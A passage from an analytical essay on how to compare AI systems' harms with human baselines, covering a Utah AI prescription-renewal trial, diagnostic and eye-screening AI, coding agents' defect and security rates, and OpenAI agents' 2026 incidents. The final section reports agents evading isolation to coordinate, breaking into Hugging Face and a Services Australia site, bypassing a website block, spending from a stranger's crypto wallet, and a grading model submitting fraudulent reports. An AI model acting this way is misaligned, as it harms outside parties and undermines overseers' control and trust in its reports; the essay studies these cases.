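Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The state can also cancel it if Doctronic breaches it and has no adequate plan to fix the problem. The term was 12 months, to October 2026, and continuing beyond that requires a new decision by the state. The agreement doesn't set a number of injuries that would automatically end the trial. Utah's newer trials, in which AI diagnoses conditions such as mild acne, have a firmer rule that requires the company to return to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

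### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, all from the first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

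The second figure is less impressive than it looks because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had not approved. Their opinions could raise the approval rate but not lower it, since nobody asked them whether the first physician had been wrong to approve any of the 91%.

The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Physicians thought these referrals were right in 69% of cases and overly cautious in 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be convenient for patients, but the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians had checked.

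These results are weak evidence because the sample was small and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But a physician had checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so this result cannot show how the system would perform alone. Even if the system had renewed 250 prescriptions by itself without serious harm, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm at 1.2%, or one in 83 renewals.

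### Why agreement is not a measure of harm

A physician and the system can agree and both be wrong, which is especially likely here because the physicians judged each case from the information the system had gathered. For example, if a patient has developed kidney disease and does not mention it, the pharmacy record will not reveal it, because it lists only the drugs the patient has collected. Both the system and the physician may then renew a drug that is no longer safe.

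Disagreements also differ enormously in importance. In the invented example below, two systems and a physician each decide on the same 10,000 requests.

| Per 10,000 requests | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the physician | 99.5% | 95% |
| Harmful renewals that both approve | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful renewals that only the system approves | 15 | 2 |
| Harmful renewals that only the physician approves | 5 | 5 |
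| Total harmful renewals by the system | 35 | 22 |
| Total harmful renewals by the physician | 25 | 25 |

System A would pass both of Legion's thresholds even though it causes 40% more harm than the physician, while System B would fail both even though it causes 12% less. System A disagrees with the physician on only 50 requests, but 15 of those disagreements are dangerous mistakes. System B disagrees on 500, mostly because it refuses to renew drugs that would have done no harm. The state's analysis of disagreements would also miss the 20 harmful renewals that both systems and the physician approve.

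A small trial can easily miss System A's mistakes. They occur in 0.15% of requests, so a trial of 250 requests has about a 69% chance of including none.

Agreement with physicians is still a useful early check, because a system that constantly contradicts them on simple renewals is probably defective. But showing a positive risk balance requires the state to follow patients and count strokes, bleeds, hospital visits and deaths, including among patients whose renewals the system refused.

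### A careful doctor, a busy doctor or no doctor

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the trial only after it launched. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, also raised concerns and called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

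The state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This answers the objection to the first phase, but not to later phases. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

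The board described how a careful physician renews a prescription, while the state's May memorandum described ordinary practice, in which a covering clinician often approves requests from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill, usually without seeing the patient's full medical record. The disagreement resembles the one over whether to use a careful and competent driver or an average driver as the benchmark, except that nobody has good figures for either kind of doctor. The state acknowledged in the memorandum that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited.

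It also concedes that emergency refills are an imperfect comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them. Missing test results matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's system mainly handles.

Without the service, some patients would get no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that links failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 American deaths a year. The memorandum therefore weighs the service's marginal risk, meaning the harm the service adds to what already happens, against the harm it prevents by making drugs easier to get.

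The choice between these baselines can change whether the balance is positive or negative. As an example with invented figures, suppose the system causes 20 serious harms per 10,000 requests.

| What would happen without the system | Serious harms per 10,000 requests | Risk balance |
|---|---|---|
| A careful physician reviews the request | 10 | Negative |
| A busy clinician approves it from a queue | 30 | Positive |
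| The patient goes without the drug | 100 | Positive |

A real service would attract a mixture of these patients. If some would otherwise have seen a careful physician and the rest would have gone without, the balance is positive once more than one in nine belong to the second group:

10 + 90*x* > 20

*x* > 1/9

The 22.1% figure does not show whether Doctronic's users pass that mark. Someone without a regular doctor may still get an emergency refill or use one of Doctronic's own $39 video visits. The system also cannot prevent most of the 125,000 deaths. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, and he includes in that share people who cannot afford the drug, which a free renewal does not pay for.

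The answer also depends on the drug. Going without a blood thinner can lead to a stroke, but renewing it for someone with internal bleeding can kill them. Going without an allergy pill is mostly unpleasant. One of the memorandum's arguments for the list is that it leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also proposes requiring laboratory results for patients on some blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, so the list evidently included some drugs that need monitoring.

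Lack of access is a fair baseline for a patient who has no alternative, and refusing that patient a reasonably safe renewal would be hard to defend. As a general standard, however, it would let places with worse access to care accept more dangerous systems. French tramway rules do not allow a similar comparison with car traffic for this reason. The state could reduce the problem by asking each patient how they would otherwise have obtained the drug, but the agreement does not specifically require Doctronic to ask.

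The baseline will matter more as AI takes on more tasks. In October, Utah approved three more trials that could eventually let AI provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Better diagnoses in simulation

Agreement with physicians is an even worse test if the AI is better than they are. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

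On the hard cases, the two diagnosticians could both be right at most 36% of the time and both be wrong at most 17% of the time. They could therefore agree on at most 53% of diagnoses, so a regulator who required 98% agreement would reject the better diagnostician.

Unlike Utah's agreement rates, Microsoft's comparison scores both physicians and MAI-DxO against a known answer. But it counts every error equally, however harmful. On the emergency cases, physicians made 53 errors per 100 and MAI-DxO made 20, so MAI-DxO would do more harm overall if its average error were more than 2.65 times as harmful as a physician's. That could happen if it rarely confused minor infections but sometimes sent home patients who were having heart attacks. The study gives no particular reason to expect this, and MAI-DxO's lead is large.

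Diagnosis is also only one step in treating someone. Real patients forget symptoms, refuse tests and fail to return, and a correct diagnosis does not help them if nobody treats the disease in time. Tests and treatments can injure patients. A hospital would have to compare what happens to patients with and without the system, preferably by assigning them at random.

### Diabetic eye disease

Screening for diabetic eye disease comes closer to such a comparison. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina without a doctor, on 819 people with diabetes in American primary care clinics. They judged its results against specialist graders' readings of more detailed images. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

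A specialist examination would catch some cases the system misses, but many patients never have one. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second.

The two trials give a rough idea of how much access matters. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, a system with the accuracy and attendance seen in the trials would find 872. Eye doctors who never missed a case would find all 1,000 if everyone came, but only 220 if 22% did. This estimate combines accuracy from one group of patients with attendance from another. It also counts cases found rather than sight saved, which depends on whether those patients then get treatment.

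## Coding agents compared with human programmers

Programmers leave a much fuller record of their mistakes than doctors who renew prescriptions. Public sites such as GitHub store every change to thousands of open-source projects, along with who proposed it, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it. Programmers call a proposed change a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the software or reject.

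AI agents now open pull requests too. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, had 456,535 by July 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) gives a later total of 932,791. These pull requests come from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Researchers can compare the agents with people who worked on the same projects in the same months. Most comparisons use code changes from before August 2025, and today's agents are much more capable.

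### Accepted, reverted and fixed

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev with 4,027 human ones. It checked whether anyone reverted (undid) the merged changes within 90 days.

| | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
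| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Human programmers | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

Across all the agents, about 7.7% of merged changes were reverted, well below the human rate. Without Codex, the figure is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

Codex's result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects where agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from those projects. The revert figures include 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 45% of Codex's pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. Kraishan also identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages, which misses changes that someone rewrote without saying so in the message.

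A low acceptance rate does not prove that agents write worse code, partly because human programmers often merge their own pull requests without approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans', and projects merged nearly all of these. Among those without such approval, 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans' were still merged, the latter mostly by the people who wrote them. So roughly 29 of every 100 human pull requests were merged without anyone else's approval, compared with 8 of every 100 from agents.

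In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that repaired something an earlier one had broken. They searched the 30 days after each merge for fixes to the same files. A language model, which they had checked against human judgments, then decided whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Such a fix followed 3.68% of agents' merged changes and 2.34% of human ones over the same months. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Codex had the highest fix rate of the five agents, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study.

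Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines were replaced about as often as human lines, but more of the changes to agents' lines were repairs. Bug fixes replaced 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days. The rate of corrections of all kinds was 49% higher for agents' lines (interval 5% to 112%).

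The choice of method can decide such results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of how long code lasts before someone modifies it. People modified Devin's code sooner than human-written code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared the two across projects and treated every line as independent. That number fell to 3 after the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. In earlier work, a loose search for the keyword "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" tag that agents add to their changes, which made agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance.

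Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and found that the result on corrections depended on how they sorted changes into repairs and other work. Still, Xia and Miller's sorting agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 changes, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. Agents' merged code from this period probably needed somewhat more repair than human code, though both intervals extend almost to no difference.

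### Security flaws

The security results conflict more sharply. Kraishan searched for risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Xia and Miller used a scanning tool called Semgrep and found 14% more security warnings per line in agents' code than in humans' code. Serious warnings were 51% more common. *SWE-chat* (2026), which draws on real sessions with coding agents, also used Semgrep and found that commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits.

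The studies used different tools, and one counted pull requests while another counted lines. Code that matches a pattern or triggers a warning is not necessarily exploitable. Kraishan's list of patterns covers only eight types of weakness, so agents may have the lower figure only because they avoid the obvious ones.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample. This share doesn't show whether AI introduces vulnerabilities at a lower rate than people, because it also depends on how much code each wrote. If people had written 90% of the code and introduced 75% of the vulnerabilities, AI would have introduced three times as many vulnerabilities per line as people did.

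### When agents get the easy work

A fair comparison starts with tasks of equal difficulty. In the invented example below, an agent is 50% more likely than a person to introduce a defect, whether the task is easy or hard.

| | Human programmers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy changes with a defect | 2% | 3% |
| Hard changes with a defect | 20% | 30% |
| Share of changes that are easy | 50% | 90% |
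| All changes with a defect | 11% | 5.7% |

Overall, the agent seems about twice as safe, because the human programmers kept most of the hard tasks. If the agent took on the same mix of tasks as the programmers, its defect rate would be 16.5%. A company that looked only at the bottom row would give the agent the hard tasks and get more defects.

The agents in AIDev may have had easier tasks than the human programmers. Kraishan suggests that people may give agents limited, well-specified tasks, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted maintenance work more often than new features or bug fixes. Comparing people and agents within one project does not remove this bias, because the same project has both easy and hard tasks. Task selection can also make agents look worse, for instance if people use them to clean up old, neglected code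 where any change is likely to break something.

The best remedy is to assign tasks at random. A project could collect a few hundred requests, have maintainers rate their difficulty, and toss a coin to decide whether a person or an agent handles each one. None of the studies that followed merged code did this, since they all used records of work that people had already assigned.

### Review, later flaws and harm to users

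Both sets of changes then have to go through the same review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among pull requests with a recorded review in the same projects, 8% of those by agents and 25% of those by humans had only human reviewers. AI tools took part in reviewing the rest.

Most of these studies follow only merged code, so their results depend on review. If maintainers reject an agent's worst work, the merged code will look better than the agent's average work. Merged code is the right thing to measure for a project that will keep reviewing the agent's work, but not for one that plans to let the agent merge changes by itself. Xia and Miller found that when the share of pull requests a project merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, later changes replaced agents' lines about 6% faster relative to human lines. Projects that skip reviews may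 have other bad habits, so this doesn't prove that skipping review caused the faster replacement.

Researchers also have to wait for flaws to appear. Thirty or 90 days is long enough to catch a crash on startup, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. If a project scans agents' code every night and human code once a year, it will find more flaws in the agents' code even if both are equally flawed.

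The final step is to measure harm to users. A bug that misplaces a button and a bug that exposes a million passwords each add one to a count of bugs. Harm also depends on how long a bug stays in the software. If agents introduced 1.6 times as many bugs but projects removed them twice as fast, users would spend 20% less time exposed to bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found no sign of such a difference in speed, since half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week for both groups.

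Counts of reverts, fixes and scanner warnings contain almost none of this information about users. They also leave out any harm an agent does outside its assigned task, such as breaking into another computer.

### What FrontierCode measures

A benchmark avoids the selection problem by giving every model the same tasks. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's change. Their employer, Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin, released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

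A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria, which cover correctness, design and thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in another, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%.

A model could score 45.5% by earning perfect marks on a little under half of the tasks and zero on the rest, or by passing every blocking criterion and earning a little under half of the marks on each task. The second model would be much more useful to a maintainer, so the score does not measure the share of a model's changes that maintainers would merge.

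A risk balance would also need a score for human programmers on the same tasks, and they would probably score below 100%. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. During one audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own version.

Even with a human score, code quality would be only a partial measure of harm. A maintainer may reject a safe change because it duplicates existing code or lacks tests. Messy code makes later mistakes more likely, so rejecting it may eventually prevent some harm. But a change that satisfies every criterion can still contain a rare flaw that nobody thought to test for, and the damage it does depends on who uses the software.

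### Fewer defects per change, more defects in total

Suppose a company's programmers make 100 changes a month, and 10 contain a defect. The company brings in agents, which halve the defect rate but triple the number of changes:

Before: 100 × 10% = 10 defects

After: 300 × 5% = 15 defects

Users get 50% more defects even though each change is twice as safe, because there are more changes. The same thing can happen in driving when cheap rides lead people to travel more. The increase in volume is likely to be larger in software, because an agent can write a program that nobody would have paid a person to write.

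A positive risk balance compares agents and people on the same work, so it covers only the 100 changes that people would have made anyway. For those, the agents cut defects from 10 to 5. The other 200 changes replace no human work and add 10 defects. A manager deciding who should write a particular change should use the defect rate per task. A regulator who wants to know whether hospital software is becoming more dangerous needs the total number of defects, much as the test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is whether the roads as a whole become safer.

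The rate per change is also easy to manipulate. An agent can halve its defects per change by splitting every change in two, without improving anything. Changes are also a much less consistent unit than miles. In Kraishan's sample, the median Claude Code pull request altered 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one. The amount people use the software would be a better measure of exposure, since a defect in a program that nobody runs is harmless.

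More changes can also raise the defect rate. If the number of changes triples while the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a third as much attention.

A balance of harms should include the harm that the extra software prevents, but not the convenience or profit it brings. Some of the 200 extra changes might repair old defects, and in this example, repairing more than five of similar severity would make the total better than before. The German ethics commission did not let cheaper journeys compensate for injuries, and by the same reasoning a popular new shopping feature should not compensate for stolen card details.

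A society may still reasonably accept a little more harm in exchange for a lot of useful software, as it did with cars. But that is a cost-benefit judgment, and calling it a positive risk balance would hide the increase in total harm. That judgment should also consider who benefits, because the people whose data leaks may never have wanted the new feature.

### Programmers who already use AI

All of these comparisons require data on people working without AI, which is becoming scarce. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day.

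Researchers usually recognize agents' work by account names and tags, so they can mistake untagged AI code for human code. Codex leaves a tag on fewer than 2% of its commits, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Xia and Miller acknowledge that their sample of human code may include text pasted from an AI tool, which would tend to make human and AI code look more alike.

Counting agent-written changes as human can hide how much worse agents are. If people working alone introduce 2 defects per 100 changes and agents introduce 3, the agents' defect rate is 50% higher. But if agents wrote half of the changes labeled as human, the apparent human rate would be 2.5, and the agents' rate would seem only 20% higher. If agents wrote all of them, the two rates would be identical, no matter how many defects agents introduced.

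One option is to use records from before coding agents existed. But programmers then used different libraries and faced different attacks, so the comparison would become less relevant every year. Another option is to pay programmers to work without AI in an experiment. But those who have used agents daily for years may be out of practice, which would make the agents look better than they would against earlier programmers.

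The more practical baseline is how programmers work now, which is mostly with AI. The test then measures how much risk a company adds by giving an agent more independence. *SWE-chat* found that code written almost entirely by agents had 3.2 times the vulnerability rate of code that people and agents wrote together, and 3.8 times the rate of human-only code. On this measure, giving agents more independence fails the test against either baseline, unless the people who did so were also doing riskier work.

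However, a mixed baseline can let standards slip. If people working with AI cause 20% more harm than people used to cause alone, a new agent that is 10% safer than current practice still causes 8% more harm than people did alone. Requiring new agents to at least match the old human record as well would prevent this until software had changed too much for a meaningful comparison.

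## OpenAI's agents and the missing human baseline

Comparisons of code quality leave out what an agent does to other people's computers while it works. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. To decide whether such agents have a positive risk balance, a regulator would need to know how often people break into others' systems while doing comparable work, and there seems to be no good record of that.

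### What the agents did

Much of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models. For this investigation, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because the investigators did much of the analysis with AI tools that they describe as often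 unreliable.

Many of the agents had a task with no solution. They soon worked out how to forge the proof, but expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later took control of part of OpenAI's research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

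A week before that alert, another OpenAI agent had broken into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a different agency, the agent broke into the Services Australia site and read some internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, in an email that staff noticed a day and a half later.

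In September, OpenAI promised in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* to track and disclose cases of misalignment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 by mid-October. In one, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

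### An employee, an insider or a contractor

The obvious baseline is an employee doing the same task. In the Medicare case, this would be an analyst whose manager has asked for a study of medical spending. An analyst who could not get the figures would probably write to the agency, use older data or give up. The share who would break into the website is probably close to zero. But nobody records how many analysts are refused data and what they do next, so the human rate is not known precisely enough to compare with an AI agent's rate, which may also be close to zero.

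In the Hugging Face case, it is hard to imagine a human employee to compare the agents with. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. No employer hires thousands of security specialists, gives many of them an impossible exercise and leaves them to work on it for days. A person given such an exercise would have complained to a manager on the first day.

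The rate of insider wrongdoing looks more promising as a baseline, because employers and auditors count some of it. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reports 6,042 privacy incidents at Services Australia over the three financial years from 2022–23 to 2024–25, or about 2,000 a year. In the last of those years, the agency notified the privacy regulator of 89 data breaches. Using human staff instead of an agent evidently carries risks too. But a privacy incident can be an accident, such as putting a letter in the wrong envelope, so the total is a poor guide to how often staff deliberately access things they should not. The agent's breach exposed no personal information, so it might not have counted as a privacy incident at all.

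Detection also differs, because OpenAI keeps transcripts of what its agents do and can search them months later, while an employee who looks through a colleague's files may leave no trace. Similarly, robotaxi companies had to report minor crashes that human drivers often left unreported. The term "insider" fits what the agents did on OpenAI's network, but they were outsiders to Hugging Face and Services Australia.

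An outside contractor is a closer match for the way companies use agents. Businesses pay specialists to attack their systems under contracts that list which systems they may access. Courts and insurers see some cases where a contractor exceeds those limits, but calculating how often this happens would also require knowing how many jobs went well.

The contractor is more useful as a standard of conduct, like the careful and competent driver. A good contractor stays within the contract and asks when it is unclear. Judging the Hugging Face agents by this standard requires no statistics. They fail it because many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. But a standard of conduct cannot show whether the risk balance is positive, because an agent that exceeds its instructions once in a billion jobs fails the standard and might still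 do less harm than the contractors it replaces. Contractors also have a reputation to protect, can be sued, and take on a few jobs at a time rather than thousands.

### An earlier model, or nobody

Developers do have data on their earlier models, and can give an old model and a new one the same tasks under the same conditions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The main model was an internal one notable for its persistence. Comparing the two models' rates of activity also requires knowing how many agents ran on each. The models were equally active per agent if 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the internal model was 19 times as active if half of them did.

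Even a proper comparison would have a serious weakness, since an earlier model may have a clean record only because it was not skilled enough to break in. Some safety rules for frontier models rely on comparisons with existing models, but an agent that does less harm than an existing model may still do more harm than a person.

Sometimes the realistic alternative is that nobody does the task. OpenAI could have left Australian medical spending unstudied without hurting anyone. The baseline is then zero harm, and an agent with any chance of causing harm fails the test, however useful it is. The baseline does include harm when the task itself prevents harm, such as finding security flaws in hospital software or getting a drug to a patient in Utah who would otherwise go without it.

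A better version of this baseline is the same agent, but one that stops when it gets stuck. Waymo made a similar comparison in its school-bus recall, measuring the danger against a car that stayed still. An ExploitGym agent that had stopped would have harmed nobody and scored just as well. OpenAI has since begun to reward its models in training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This comparison gives engineers something to fix and needs no data on people. But without data on how staff would do the same work, it does not help a company choose between agents and staff.

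### Counting runs and adding up harms

Even if someone found a human rate, the agents' rate would still depend on what counts as exposure. Miles are an imperfect unit for driving, but they apply to everyone on the road. For agents, the possible units give counts that differ by orders of magnitude. METR gives the number of agents in the evaluation only as tens of thousands, and Information Age quotes OpenAI as having reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the table assumes a specific number for each.

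| Exposure | Size | Share that attacked Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | 1,200 | 58% |
| Agents in the evaluation | 20,000 (assumed) | 3.5% |
| Runs in OpenAI's review | 2 billion (assumed) | 0.000035% |

The smallest share is one attacker in about 2.9 million runs. Converting this into human working years is unreliable, because one run may answer a short question while another lasts for days. If a person completes 1,000 comparable tasks a year, the share equals one attacker for every 2,900 working years. An employer with 2,900 staff would then have about one a year, which would be alarming. If the 700 agents count as one attack, the rate falls to one attack in 2 million working years, which would be reassuring.

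A list of incidents cannot show whether OpenAI's agents do less harm than humans doing the same work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries on how the United States could collect reports of AI incidents.

That 2025 paper defines an incident as an event that "did or could have caused harm", which sensibly includes near misses. But incident reports give only the number of incidents, and calculating a rate also requires the amount of work the agents did. IIHS asked robotaxi companies for their mileage for the same reason. Also, most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's list happened in May or June and came to light months later, so a low count for a recent quarter is weak evidence that the agents have improved.

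The harms are also hard to add together. Junietz and colleagues could rank a light injury below a death, but no similar scale covers an unauthorized payment, a copied file and a fraudulent report. The Medicare breach cost little beyond the investigation and the work of moving the data. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive". Counting each unauthorized entry as one incident would give that breach the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face. Some misbehavior does no measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes agents filling a dormant wiki with posts, an incident that does not clearly fit any category in Europe's rules for reporting serious incidents.

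Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than its products have. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The July figures could therefore greatly overstate the danger to customers. But if customers ran 100 times as many risky tasks as OpenAI tested, there would be just as many break-ins even at a hundredth of the rate.

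Tests can also make agents look too safe. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that some failures appear only once the full range of real users start using a model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that short tests may miss behavior that develops over long tasks or repeated interactions.

A comparison of error rates would not count deliberate misuse, because an agent that steals passwords on a criminal's instructions has made no mistake. The human equivalent is a dishonest programmer, who may refuse the job and works at a limited speed. A risk balance for an agent sold to the public should include this harm, but the staff of a law-abiding company are not a suitable baseline for it.

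### One failure worth 10 billion dollars

An invented example shows what happens when the largest harm is also the rarest. An agent takes over work from a company's staff and saves 15 million dollars a year in routine errors. It could also cause one failure that costs 10 billion dollars, which the staff could not. If *p* is the probability of that failure in a given year, the yearly balance is:

15 million − (*p* × 10 billion)

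This is zero when *p* is 0.0015 (0.15%) and negative when *p* is higher. By the rule of three, it would take a clean record of about 3/0.0015 = 2,000 years to show, without other evidence, that the probability is lower.

| Yearly probability of the failure | Yearly balance | Chance of ten years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +$14 million | 99.9% |
| 0.15% | 0 | 98.5% |
| 1% | −$85 million | 90.4% |

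After ten good years, the company would have saved 150 million dollars but still would not know which row of the table applied to it. The savings are easy to see in the accounts, so managers are likely to give them too much weight.

Human staff can cause disasters too. If the people in the example had a 0.1% chance each year of causing the same failure, the agent's probability could be as high as 0.25% before the balance turned negative. A reliable rate of serious insider wrongdoing would be valuable here, but the available figures do not provide one.

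OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so ten billion dollars is not an extreme figure by the industry's own standards. For a failure costing 200 billion dollars, the break-even probability falls to 0.0075% a year, and the clean record would have to last 40,000 years.

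Running more copies solves the problem only if the copies fail independently. Two thousand companies using the agent for one year add up to 2,000 years of experience. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If failures are independent, the companies would expect two failures a year and have only about a 14% chance of a year without any, so they would soon learn how dangerous the agent was.

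Now suppose the failures are correlated, because a single event with a 0.1% yearly chance would trigger the same fault in every copy. The companies would have a 99.9% chance of a year without failures, and they would learn hardly more about the fault from that year than from one company's record. If the event did happen, they would lose 20 trillion dollars at once.

In both cases, the expected loss is 20 billion dollars a year and the savings are 30 billion, so the risk balance is equally positive. But the two cases are not equally acceptable. An economy can absorb two 10-billion-dollar failures a year with help from insurers and unaffected companies, while a 20-trillion-dollar loss would leave few unaffected companies to help. The German commission had a similar worry when it ruled out cars whose weaknesses could permanently destroy confidence in road transport.

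People also fail together, for instance when everyone follows the same bad manual, but they usually differ more than copies of one program do. The July agents also varied somewhat. Some read about the attack and declined to take part, while others influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover real outside systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Testing that agent alone would have shown its hesitation but not its later decision to go ahead.

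Counting near misses could shorten the wait. If one in 100 unauthorized break-ins led to the 10-billion-dollar failure, the break-even rate of break-ins would be 15% a year, and 20 years without a break-in would be enough. Twenty independent copies could accumulate those 20 years in one calendar year. But the calculation depends on the one-in-100 figure, which engineers cannot estimate from a record that contains no disasters.

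### Splitting the agent's work into tasks

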